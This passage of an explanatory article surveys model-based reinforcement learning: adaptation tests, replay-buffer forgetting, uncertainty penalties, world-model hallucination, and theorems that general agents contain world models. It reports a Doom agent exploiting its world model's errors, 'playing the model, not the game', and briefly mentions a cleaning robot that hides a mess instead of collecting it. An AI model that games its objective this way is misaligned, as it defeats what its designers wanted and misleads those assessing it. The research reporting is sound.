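3. An optional third phase keeps the new rewards and lets episodes start anywhere again. It shows whether an agent that failed the second phase can learn the new task at all.

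At intervals, the testers freeze learning and start the agent from places all over the environment. The agent passes if it performs close to optimally in both of the first two phases.

In the corridor, suppose the lower exit gives a reward of 4, the upper exit gives a reward of 2, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the middle cell, going down is worth 3.6 and going up is worth 1.8. The lower reward then drops to 1 while the agent is shut in the bottom cell. Going down from the middle cell is now worth only 0.9, so the agent should go up, although it has not been in the middle cell since the change. A model-free agent cannot work this out from what happens in the bottom cell, but a model-based agent can if it combines the new reward with what it learned earlier about the rest of the corridor.

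An agent can have a model and still fail the test. Wan and colleagues first tried three simple agents that store their models in tables. All three learned the first phase equally fast, but only one adapted in the second. One of the others updated only the value of the cell it was in, so the change at T1 never affected the values of cells outside the zone. The third used only its first action to predict where it would be after two steps, so its predictions depended on how it used to behave. These two agents mostly wandered back and forth during the tests and earned less than a model-free agent, which kept walking to T1 and collecting its reward of 1.

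MuZero had already failed the original test in 2020. Wan and colleagues think it failed partly because it updates values only along the paths it actually takes. They then tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, an earlier agent related to Dreamer that plans while it acts. Neither agent adapted when controlling a two-part arm from images, with the two targets in opposite corners.

### Outdated data and forgetting

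These two agents failed because of their replay buffers. In the second phase, a large buffer still holds many visits to T1 from the first phase. If half of the stored visits record a reward of 4 and half a reward of 1, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 2.5. That is more than the 2 available at T2, so the agent keeps heading for T1. New visits have to make up more than two thirds of the total before the prediction for T1 falls below 2. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 for T1 at the end of the second phase.

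Wan and colleagues tried emptying the buffer when the task changed and refilling it with 50 episodes of random movement. The model then predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. This is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights produce the predictions for every place, so training on one place alone overwrites what the network had learned about the others.

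Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved the dilemma by changing what the buffer discards. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest entry when it is full, whereas theirs drops the oldest entry from the neighbourhood of the new one. New visits to T1 therefore replace old visits to T1, and the memories of T2 remain. A separate network identifies neighbours by learning from random movement to give similar descriptions to places one step apart. With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed the test, and DreamerV2 predicted about 1 for T1. In another test, with a car in a valley, a simpler agent passed with about 30,000 stored steps, whereas the version with an ordinary buffer failed with 4.5 million.

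The method has been shown to work only for changes in reward, in places that are easy to explore by moving at random. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) goes further by giving the agent a separate reward predictor for each part of the environment. A classifier detects rewards that do not fit earlier experience. The agent then deletes the old data for that part, freezes the rest of the model and retrains only that part's predictor. Dreamer and PlaNet adapted much faster this way than with local forgetting. They also coped with noisy rewards and with a zone around T1 that became slippery. However, the agent divides the environment by reward, and the test has three clearly different reward levels. Such clear divisions would be harder to find in Minecraft.

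Other changes add something new to the world without making old data false. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) let the curious agent Plan2Explore explore an empty arena for 500,000 steps and then added a magenta ball. The agent took ten times as long to begin interacting with the ball as it did when the ball was there from the start. Animals, by contrast, investigate an object sooner if it appears in a place they already know. Even after Plan2Explore had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps, its model represented the ball poorly, because the training data was sampled uniformly from a buffer that held mostly data from the empty arena.

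Curious Replay makes the agent train more often on experience that is new or badly predicted. It gives each stored step $i$ a priority

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|\mathcal L_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

where $v_i$ is how often the agent has already trained on the step, $\mathcal L_i$ is the model's loss on it, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With the published settings, $c = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the first term falls to about 282 after ten uses and to 8 after twenty. The second term keeps difficult steps in circulation.

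With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times as fast as before. In three control tasks where the developers released a constraint on the simulated body partway through, DreamerV2's average return 250,000 steps after the change was 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it. Curious Replay also raised DreamerV3's score on Crafter from 14.5 to 19.4, compared with about 50 for people. It made practically no difference to DreamerV3 on 20 tasks that never changed. Kauvar and colleagues did not design the method for changes in reward, and it could backfire when rewards change. Once the model has learned the new reward at T1, its predictions no longer match the old records of a reward of 4, so the agent might train on those records more often.

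DreamerV2 is two generations older than Dreamer 4, so these tests do not show how a current agent would perform. But the cause remains, because DreamerV3 still learns from a buffer of past experience and Dreamer 4 from fixed recordings, and neither has a mechanism for recognizing that a stored reward is out of date.

### Playing the model instead of the game

A model can also mislead an agent in a world that never changes. In the classic example, from *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a level of the game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100.

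Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress the images, and another learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 weights entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary search for the weights that kept the agent alive longest.

In early experiments, the controller took advantage of errors in the model. This is called model exploitation, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as "playing the model, not the game". The controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the model from shooting at all, or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these tricks do not work in the real game. The model had learned only from random play, so its predictions went wrong when the agent moved in ways that random play seldom produces. The controller could also read the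 model's internal state, which made the model's errors easier to exploit.

Ha and Schmidhuber made their model harder to exploit by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how much its predictions vary from one sample to the next. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
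| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never shot, whatever the agent did. The controller scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly below random play's 210 in the real game. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made tricks that exploited the model unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, it beat the previous best real-game score of 820, although its scores varied widely from game to game. At 1.30, the model became too difficult to learn much from.

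The scores inside the model would have led the developers to choose the worst temperature in the table. They could find the best one only by testing in the real game.

### How small errors grow

A model that is accurate for one step can still be unreliable over many. Suppose each prediction has a 1% chance of going wrong, and each step offers a reward between 0 and 1. The reward predicted after $k$ steps can be wrong only if at least one of those $k$ predictions went wrong, and the chance of that is at most $0.01k$. Over a sequence with $H$ rewards, the expected error in the total is therefore at most

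$$0.01 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)) = 0.01 \times \frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

For 15 steps, the length of DreamerV3's imagined sequences, this bound is 1.05 out of a possible 15. For 100 steps it is 49.5 out of 100, so a sequence less than seven times as long can have 47 times the error. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this bound that also allows for errors in the predicted rewards.

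The bound describes the worst case. In practice, some errors cancel out and others don't affect the reward. But a policy trained to maximize predicted reward will tend to exploit errors that raise that prediction, as the Doom agent did. Short imagined sequences limit the damage, but they make the agent rely more on the critic.

### Penalties for uncertainty

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings cannot correct such errors by acting, so it has to be careful about where it trusts its model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

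$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is an estimate of the model's error for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted return of 5 and a total uncertainty of 0.2, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 2. With $\lambda = 3$, the plans score 4.4 and 4, so the agent chooses the familiar one. With $\lambda = 1$, they score 4.8 and 8, so it chooses the unfamiliar one.

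Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's real return is at least as high as its return in the penalized model if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough. The proof starts from an exact formula that expresses the difference between the real return and the return in the model as a sum of the effects of the model's errors at each step. Under these conditions, the penalty at each step is at least as large as the harm the error can do. Improving the policy in the penalized model therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for its real return.

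The guarantee requires a large penalty for model error. If rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the general form of the proof sets $\lambda$ to $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$. An error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities then brings a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest reward the agent can get in one step. In practice, developers tune $\lambda$ and can only estimate $u$, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

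One way to estimate $u$ is to train several models from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree. Plan2Explore seeks out this disagreement to learn, while the agent here avoids it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes MOPO's penalty as disagreement, but the main version in the original paper uses the amount of noise the models predict. That measure can also penalize a coin toss even when the models predict its odds correctly.

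MOReL, another method from 2020, uses disagreement as a strict limit. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *UNIQ* (2026) describe this kind of penalty, in which the agent compares its models' predictions and treats a situation as unknown if they differ too much. Entering an unknown situation ends the imagined sequence with a large penalty. MOPO's gradual penalty, by contrast, lets the agent pass through a few unfamiliar situations if they lead to enough reward.

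Both methods depend on accurate estimates of uncertainty. *Revisiting Design Choices* notes that neural networks are notoriously hard to calibrate, especially when the new policy behaves differently from the one that collected the data. Too much caution also makes the policy worse. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings contain it.

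### Hallucinations and missing data

Recent world models generate video that looks convincing even when it is wrong. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) call this hallucination and argue that it results mainly from missing data. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, built much like Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated control tasks and kept ten more for testing.

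They found three kinds of hallucination. The model may misrepresent the current scene, for instance by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. It may generate a plausible video that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Or it may predict impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang also developed three warning signals that need no extra training. The first converts a predicted latent state into an image and back, then measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction still changes during the last denoising steps. The third generates the same future several times from different noise and compares the results. On about 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video, meaning that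 higher values went with worse predictions.

The next experiment used the first signal to collect data. In ten unfamiliar tasks, an agent imagined several courses of action and carried out the one with the strongest warning. Hansen and Wang retrained the model on the 50 episodes the agent collected per task, and compared this with other ways of collecting the same number of episodes. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well an agent performed when it planned with the retrained model.

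| New data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with the strongest warnings | 0.325 |
| Expert play | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 0.390 |

The agent performed worse with data from random actions than with no new data, so the content of the data matters more than the amount. The warning signals were useful for choosing data, though each score is based on only three test episodes per task.

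Hansen and Wang also trained the model on equal amounts of data from each task, instead of letting tasks with long episodes dominate. This reduced all three kinds of hallucination without any new data. Both results support their explanation. However, they trained only one size of model, so they have not shown how much a larger one would help, and all their tasks were simulated.

### Robot models that expect success

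Some gaps are hard to see because the recordings look complete. People who record robot demonstrations mostly keep to successes, so a model may be trained on thousands of careful grasps and hardly any clumsy ones. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four published robot models and found that the models often predicted success for actions that had failed. This may be because the data show too few alternative actions in each situation, which is also why the corridor model ignored its actions.

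Xu and colleagues spoiled successful demonstrations to different degrees, for example by making the gripper open too early. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it failed, then trained the models on the results. On 484 failed sequences from one set of simulated tasks, the share that a model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% over four training runs. With a real robot arm, the model predicted something resembling success for 10 of 30 failures, down from 27.

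A model can achieve this just by rating more sequences as failures, so Xu and colleagues also measured how well it distinguished success from failure. Given one successful and one failed sequence, the model ranked them correctly 50% of the time after the original training, which is chance, and 74% after the new training. But the share of successful sequences it wrongly rated as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures.

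The model's ratings depended on the kind of failure in its data. The gap between its average ratings of successes and failures was 0.124 when the data included 140 altered demonstrations, and 0.014 when it included 140 failures from a robot's own attempts. The altered sequences share their beginnings with successful ones, which may make the effect of the changed action easier to learn, but the two sets also differed in other ways.

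Better predictions did not lead to better control. Average success on the simulated tasks was 96.8% with ordinary training and 96.6% with the new data. In a simulated kitchen, one version of the training improved failure detection but cut success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. The method also needs someone to carry out actions that are meant to fail, which is harder to do with a car than with a cup.

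### Deciding when to trust a prediction

When an agent that uses a world model fails, either the model or the agent's way of deciding may be at fault. Zhu and colleagues proved that watching the agent may never reveal which. Suppose an agent looks two steps ahead, and its model predicts no reward further up a long corridor. It walks down and earns 1, although a reward of 2 is available further up. If that reward is two steps away, an accurate model would have led the agent to it. If it is five steps away, the agent would have missed it even with an accurate model. The agent never goes up in either case, so the recordings are identical, and someone has to test going up to tell the two cases apart.

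Their method, Dual-Frontier, does not ask whether the model is accurate in general, because accurate predictions do not guarantee good decisions. The agent instead compares the model's suggestion with what it would otherwise do, and follows the suggestion only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where $S$ is the predicted advantage of the suggestion, $B$ is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort it, and $\xi$ allows for error in estimating $S$. With a predicted advantage of 0.3, a bound of 0.1 and an allowance of 0.05, the agent follows the suggestion. If the bound is 0.4, it keeps its original action and marks the case for further testing. To set the bound, the developers compare predicted and actual advantages in a set of test cases and choose a margin large enough to cover, say, 95% of the errors.

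In small artificial worlds with 16 states, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.1% to 0.3% over 11,520 decisions. Testing untried actions raised the accuracy of finding the cause of failures from 50% to 100%. Reliable results take more tests when little is at stake, because halving the true advantage roughly quadruples the number required.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the rule on two small language models that choose software tools and fill in their settings. The text-based world model Qwen-AgentWorld suggested changes to these models' choices. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed over three benchmarks.

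| How the agent treats the suggestions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Follows all of them | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Follows the best competing rule | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| Follows the Dual-Frontier rule | 91.6 | 92.0 |

The agent did worse with a world model it always trusted than with no world model, but the same suggestions became very useful once it could reject the doubtful ones. These tasks are much shorter than a game of Minecraft, and the mathematical guarantee depends on the test cases resembling the decisions the agent will face.

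### Self-monitoring or better statistics

Local forgetting and training on spoiled demonstrations give the agent a better model but no way to tell when that model is wrong, so neither involves what Rupprecht and colleagues call meta-cognition. MOPO comes a little closer because it estimates its model's uncertainty during training, but the finished policy acts without any such check.

Alver's agent does monitor itself in this modest sense. It detects that a prediction no longer holds, works out which part of the model is affected, and changes how it learns. Dual-Frontier avoids relying on particular predictions. *MEND* (2026) describes a separate detector that scores each prediction of a frozen world model and finds the suspicious regions of the image. The system then either corrects those regions or saves the case for later training. Hansen and Wang compute their signals by running the world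 model's own networks again, so an agent can check its predictions without a separate detector.

All of these checks are statistics, but that doesn't rule out that an agent notices its errors, just as an agent can remember using a belief state, which is also a statistic. Which errors each check can catch matters more. Disagreement between models can warn an agent before it acts, but it misses errors that the models share. Five models trained on the mixed buffer would all predict a reward of about 2.5 at T1, so they would agree on a wrong prediction. Comparing predictions with what happens would expose that error, but only after the agent has acted. An agent that faces both unfamiliar places and a changing world therefore has reason to use both checks.

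An agent can score well without monitoring itself. DreamerV3 does so on more than 150 tasks, because it keeps acting in the real environment and learning from the results. In practice, an agent that learns only from recordings, or that must avoid mistakes, needs some protection from its model's errors. So far, people provide much of this protection. They chose the Doom agent's temperature by testing the agent in the real game, they tune the penalty in MOPO, and they supply the test cases from which Dual-Frontier learns how far to rely on its model.

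## Must the functions be built in separately?

People still supply many of the functions that the agents described so far lack. One way to do without this help is to give the agent a separate part for each missing function. Another is to give it a suitable objective and enough experience, and let it develop the functions itself. Both approaches have prominent defenders. Recent theorems prove that a competent agent must contain certain information, whatever its design.

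### A design with six parts

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the best-known design with separate parts. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while automated driving systems need millions of labelled examples and practice runs in simulation. He attributed this to the teenager already having a good model of the world and knowing, for instance, that a car can skid on snow. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the six modules he would build around such a model.

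| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | estimates the current state of the world from the sensors |
| World model | fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what may happen next |
| Actor | proposes sequences of actions |
| Cost | rates how bad a situation is for the agent |
| Short-term memory | keeps track of current and predicted states and their costs |
| Configurator | sets up the other modules for the task at hand |

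VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of an agent that needs something to drive in a nail. The configurator sets the perception module to look for heavy, solid objects, and the cost module to check that an object is within reach and easy to wield. The actor proposes a series of movements, the world model predicts their results, and the cost module rates them. All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to each movement would change the cost. It uses this to improve the whole series, makes the first movement, and plans again.

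The cost module also supplies the agent's motivation. One part, the intrinsic cost, never changes and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or wasted energy. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Wollowski, 2024) quotes LeCun as wanting machines whose behaviour is "driven by intrinsic objectives" instead of external rewards. But designers still have to decide what counts as discomfort, so they set the agent's motives much as they would by choosing a reward.

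Meta AI listed the proposal's unsolved problems, including how to train the critic and how to build and train the configurator. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) suggest a way to build something similar to a configurator. Their design has one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides when to use each and what data to learn from. They argue that human experts now do the controller's job by selecting data and working out training recipes, and that an AI system learns essentially nothing once people start using it. (The agents that kept training inside each Memory Maze episode are an exception.) In their design, an outer process modelled on evolution would shape the controller and the starting state of both learning systems, so nobody would write the controller's rules by hand. The agent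 would then learn within its own lifetime. They offer this as a high-level roadmap.

Rupprecht and colleagues found in their survey that motivation and meta-cognition were the most neglected of the seven functions on their list, and they recommend that future systems cover all seven. For motivation they suggest active inference, in which an agent prefers actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty and lead to outcomes it favours. For meta-cognition they suggest a global workspace, a shared store where the parts of a system can inspect each other's results.

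The survey is good evidence of what researchers have neglected, but it can't show that an agent with all seven functions would perform better. It lists a system under a function only if the system does something new there, so an agent can have a function without being listed under it. Experiments that compare agents with and without a function, such as those on curiosity in mazes, are better evidence that the function matters.

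### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve to maximize reward. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward might be how long it survives. To survive the winter, a squirrel has to recognize nuts and remember where it buried them, so a single reward can give an animal reason to develop several abilities.

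The hypothesis doesn't rule out separate modules, since an agent with a memory module can maximize reward too. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, presents the hypothesis as a claim about what may be enough to understand intelligence. The hypothesis conflicts with LeCun's approach only if people take it as advice to choose a reward, provide a rich environment and leave the rest to learning. The evidence for that advice from world models is mixed. Rewards, values and search results were enough to train MuZero's model, but DreamerV3 depended mostly on reconstructing images.

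Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a single reward number can lead an agent to acquire knowledge and imitate, but doubt that it can fully account for perception, social intelligence, language and generalization, which often involve conflicting goals. For example, a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

Suppose the speaker can behave in three ways. Pushing hard scores 10 for persuasion and 0 for trust, giving in scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on each. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the compromise always earns 4, while at least one of the other two options earns 5 or more. The agent therefore never compromises, whatever the weights, although someone who wants neither score to be terrible would. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that an agent should receive such scores separately. But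 the example only rules out weighted averages. A designer could instead reward the agent with the lower of the two scores at the end of the conversation, and the compromise would then earn the highest reward, even though the reward is a single number.

Changing goals are a more serious problem for a single reward. An agent that has only received the sum of two scores can't tell how much of the sum came from trust, so it has to learn again if trust suddenly matters more. An agent that receives both scores separately can learn about each in advance and adapt almost at once. Purely value-based world models have a similar weakness to the single reward.

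Choosing a reward is also difficult. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) mentions a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it, and notes that rewards may be unable to express some goals. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that supposed successes of the hypothesis depend on representations that designers built in. DreamerV3 had this kind of help in Minecraft, where it received a record of the items it had collected.

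*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the hypothesis but holds that a human-like agent needs a minimal set of functions, which designers can build in or the agent can learn.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) had already argued more broadly against designing minds by hand. Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a task into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a method that uses large amounts of computation overtakes the hand-designed one. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human knowledge of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

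Sutton explains this pattern by the falling cost of computation. Researchers work as if the amount of computation available were constant, which makes human knowledge look more valuable than it will be a few years later. He recommends building in only general methods, above all search and learning, that let an agent discover the structure of the world for itself.

Dreamer 4 partly supports Sutton, since it uses a general-purpose transformer in place of the recurrent network. But most of his examples concern knowledge of a particular subject, such as chess or speech. A memory module contains no such knowledge, and the agent still has to learn what to remember. Sutton also notes that modern vision systems use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. So even successful general methods have some built-in structure, and in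 the largest Memory Maze the right structure mattered more than model size.

Dupoux and colleagues' argument about human experts can also serve as a reply to Sutton. If people have to select the data and order the stages of training, their judgement limits how much an agent can gain from more computation. A controller that learned to make these choices would remove that limit. The controller would be a designed part, but it would also be the kind of general method Sutton recommends.

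### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

An agent may develop a function that nobody planned, so arguments about design can't settle whether the function is necessary. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent is good enough at reaching many different goals, anyone who can set its goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment responds to actions. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information, even if the agent learned by a model-free method.

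The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose the corridor's exits are closed and its floor is slippery, so that moving down from the middle cell works only 70% of the time. The agent must try this move ten times, and to meet its goal it must correctly bet beforehand on whether the move will work at most six times or more than six times. It moves up first to bet on "at most six" or down first to bet on "more than six".

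The agent can't change the floor, so it can only pick the likelier side. There is a 35% chance of at most six successes and a 65% chance of more than six, so a good agent moves down. If the dividing line is seven, the chances are 62% and 38%, and a good agent moves up. The switch between six and seven shows that the agent treats seven successes in ten as typical. Repeating the procedure for every action in every cell gives a model of the whole corridor, and the person setting the goals never has to watch the attempts.

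The error of this model has a limit:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, $\hat P$ is the estimate, and $n$ is the largest number of subgoals in a goal. The agent must reach every goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. With $P = 0.7$, $n = 101$ and a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$), the estimate is off by at most 0.065. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent ($\delta = 0.5$), the maximum error rises to 0.092.

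The model can miss rare events, though. If an action has a certain result once in a thousand times, the limit on the error in a perfect agent's estimate is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The agent's model may therefore contain no information about that result.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change and that the agent can reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state completely and does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that agents see only in part. An agent that chooses at random must still learn its environment, but the randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

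The goals also have to cover enough steps. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next step does not need such a model. It can choose the action most likely to work without having learned how likely it is to work.

Real agents may do well at some goals and fail completely at others, in which case the error limit above is useless. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

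This doesn't show that DreamerV3's policies contain world models, because DreamerV3 trains a separate agent for each task, so each agent has only one goal and never switches between goals.

An agent needs to know more about its environment to adapt to changes in it than to reach new goals. An earlier theorem, which Richens and colleagues compare with their own, shows that agents that can adapt to a wide range of changes must have learned which parts of the environment affect which others at the same moment. An agent can reach new goals in an unchanged environment without knowing this.

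### What low average regret requires

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes a weaker assumption about competence. The agent may do badly at some goals as long as its average regret is low. Regret is the share of achievable success that the agent misses.

Suppose one side of a bet wins 75% of the time. An agent that picks the other side in 3% of cases wins 73.5% of the time. That is 2% less than it could have won, so its regret is 0.02. In general, if the better side wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the agent picks the worse side with probability $w$, its regret is

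$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

The number $m$ is the margin of the bet. If the margin is large, an agent with low regret can rarely pick the worse side. If it is close to zero, the agent can pick the worse side every time and still have almost no regret, so we can infer little from its choices.

To bound the error of the recovered model, Nayebi separates clear bets from close ones with a cut-off, here called $m_0$. Averaged over all transitions, the error is at most

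$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1+2m_0}{1-2m_0}} + \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2m_0}{4m_0} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

where $n$ is now the number of attempts in each goal and $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. With a cut-off of 1/4, 400 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, this gives

$$\frac{\sqrt 3}{20} + 0.02 \times 1.5 \approx 0.087 + 0.030 = 0.117$$

plus a term of order $1/n$. The 0.087 allows for close bets. With 400 attempts there are 401 possible dividing lines, and at most about 35 of them produce a bet in which neither side has a 75% chance of winning. The agent might get all of those wrong. The 0.030 allows for wrong choices in clear bets, as in the example with 3% of cases. On average, then, the estimated probabilities are off by no more than about 12 percentage points. With 40,000 attempts and the same cut-off, the 0.087 would shrink to 0.009, but the 0.030 would remain, because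 longer goals can't make up for an agent that bets wrongly.

Bets can also show that an agent needs memory. In the maze with a sign at the entrance, the junction looks the same whichever way the sign pointed. Suppose the sign is right three times out of four, and the agent has to bet on whether the left turn leads to the exit. If its memory is the same after either sign, so is its bet, and its average regret is one third. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something about the sign. Nayebi proves this in general for histories that end in the same view but require opposite, confident predictions. This memory resembles a belief state, but the agent can leave out any difference that its tasks never test.

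These bets show only whether the agent considers an event more or less likely than not. To find the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. If a good agent prefers the event to a 60% lottery but prefers an 80% lottery to the event, the probability is between 60% and 80%.

The theorem about memory implies more when the tasks have more structure. Suppose half the tasks involve navigation and half involve using tools. An agent with low average regret must then keep the information that each group requires. With an average regret of 0.02 and a margin of 1/4, the agent can confuse pasts that call for opposite bets in at most 12% of the cases within either group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. A single list of numbers could hold both kinds of information, so informational modularity doesn't require separate modules.

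Now suppose the corridor's reward is at the lower exit in some periods and at the upper exit in others, and the agent can't see which kind of period it is in. To do well in both, its memory must differ between them. Nayebi compares such memory variables with emotions, since they can influence behaviour across many tasks, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. The result assumes that the agent already does well in both kinds of period. It doesn't explain how an agent that has known only one kind would notice the change.

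### Information without a separate part

Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a world model. Their theorem supports this only for implicit world models, because it shows that the agent contains information about how its environment works, but not where that information is stored or whether the agent plans with it. In principle, an agent could be an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. Someone could recover a model of the environment from that table, although no part of the table makes predictions. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer an agent with a separate world model, although a separate model can still make learning faster.

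The theorems also assume an agent that is already competent and don't address how much experience it took to become so. Curiosity and imagination training mainly affect this earlier learning, so the theorems can't show that an agent needs either, and they don't require the agent to check its own predictions.

The recovered model covers only part of imagination. It predicts what an action will do, but Nayebi shows that it generally can't be used to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, if the agent slipped while moving down, the model doesn't show whether it would also have slipped if it had moved up instead.

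All these results assume interaction, because the agent has to act on the goals it receives. They don't assume that the agent has a body, since a state can be the contents of a database as well as a position in a room.

### Adding a workspace to Dreamer

Experiments can still show whether a designed part helps. In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) gave a Dreamer-like agent a global workspace, the part that Rupprecht and colleagues recommend for meta-cognition. Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988 to explain human consciousness. The theory holds that specialized parts of the mind compete to place information in a shared space, where the other parts can use it.

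The agent has to move a shape to the centre of a small image and turn it to point upwards. It receives the image and a list of the shape's properties, including its position, size and colour. Two networks compress these inputs into $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the workspace combines them:

$$z = \tanh\big(\alpha\, e_1(u_1) + (1-\alpha)\, e_2(u_2)\big)$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are small encoder networks, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the image gets. The workspace first learns to make the two encoded inputs agree and to recover both from $z$, for any $\alpha$. When $\alpha = 0$, it must reconstruct the image from the list alone. The agent then learns a world model that predicts $z$ and trains its policy in imagination.

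Maytié and colleagues counted the steps each agent needed to reach 75% of the best return any agent achieved. They also removed one input after training. PPO is the model-free algorithm from the DreamerV3 comparisons, and the agents with "compressed inputs" use the same two compression networks without a workspace.

| Agent | Steps to reach 75% | Still works with one input missing |
|---|---|---|
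| PPO, image only | just under 1,000,000 | has only one input |
| PPO, compressed inputs | 400,000 | no |
| PPO with workspace | 200,000 | yes |
| Dreamer | 200,000 | no |
| Dreamer, compressed inputs | 200,000 | no |
| Dreamer-like agent with workspace | 20,000 | yes |

The agent with both a world model and a workspace needed 20,000 steps, a tenth as many as agents with only one of them. Compression can't explain this, because it made no difference to Dreamer's speed. However, the 20,000 steps don't include the data the workspace learned from beforehand, and Maytié and colleagues tested the combined agent in only one, fairly simple environment.

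The agent's robustness also depended on human help. When Maytié and colleagues removed an input, they set $\alpha$ to make the workspace ignore it, so the agent didn't have to detect the loss. The workspace had learned to work with a single input, while the ordinary agents always trained with both. A Dreamer that sometimes lost an input during training might have become robust as well, but the experiment didn't include one. The workspace also lacks the competition that the theory describes, because both inputs have equal weight unless someone changes the weights.

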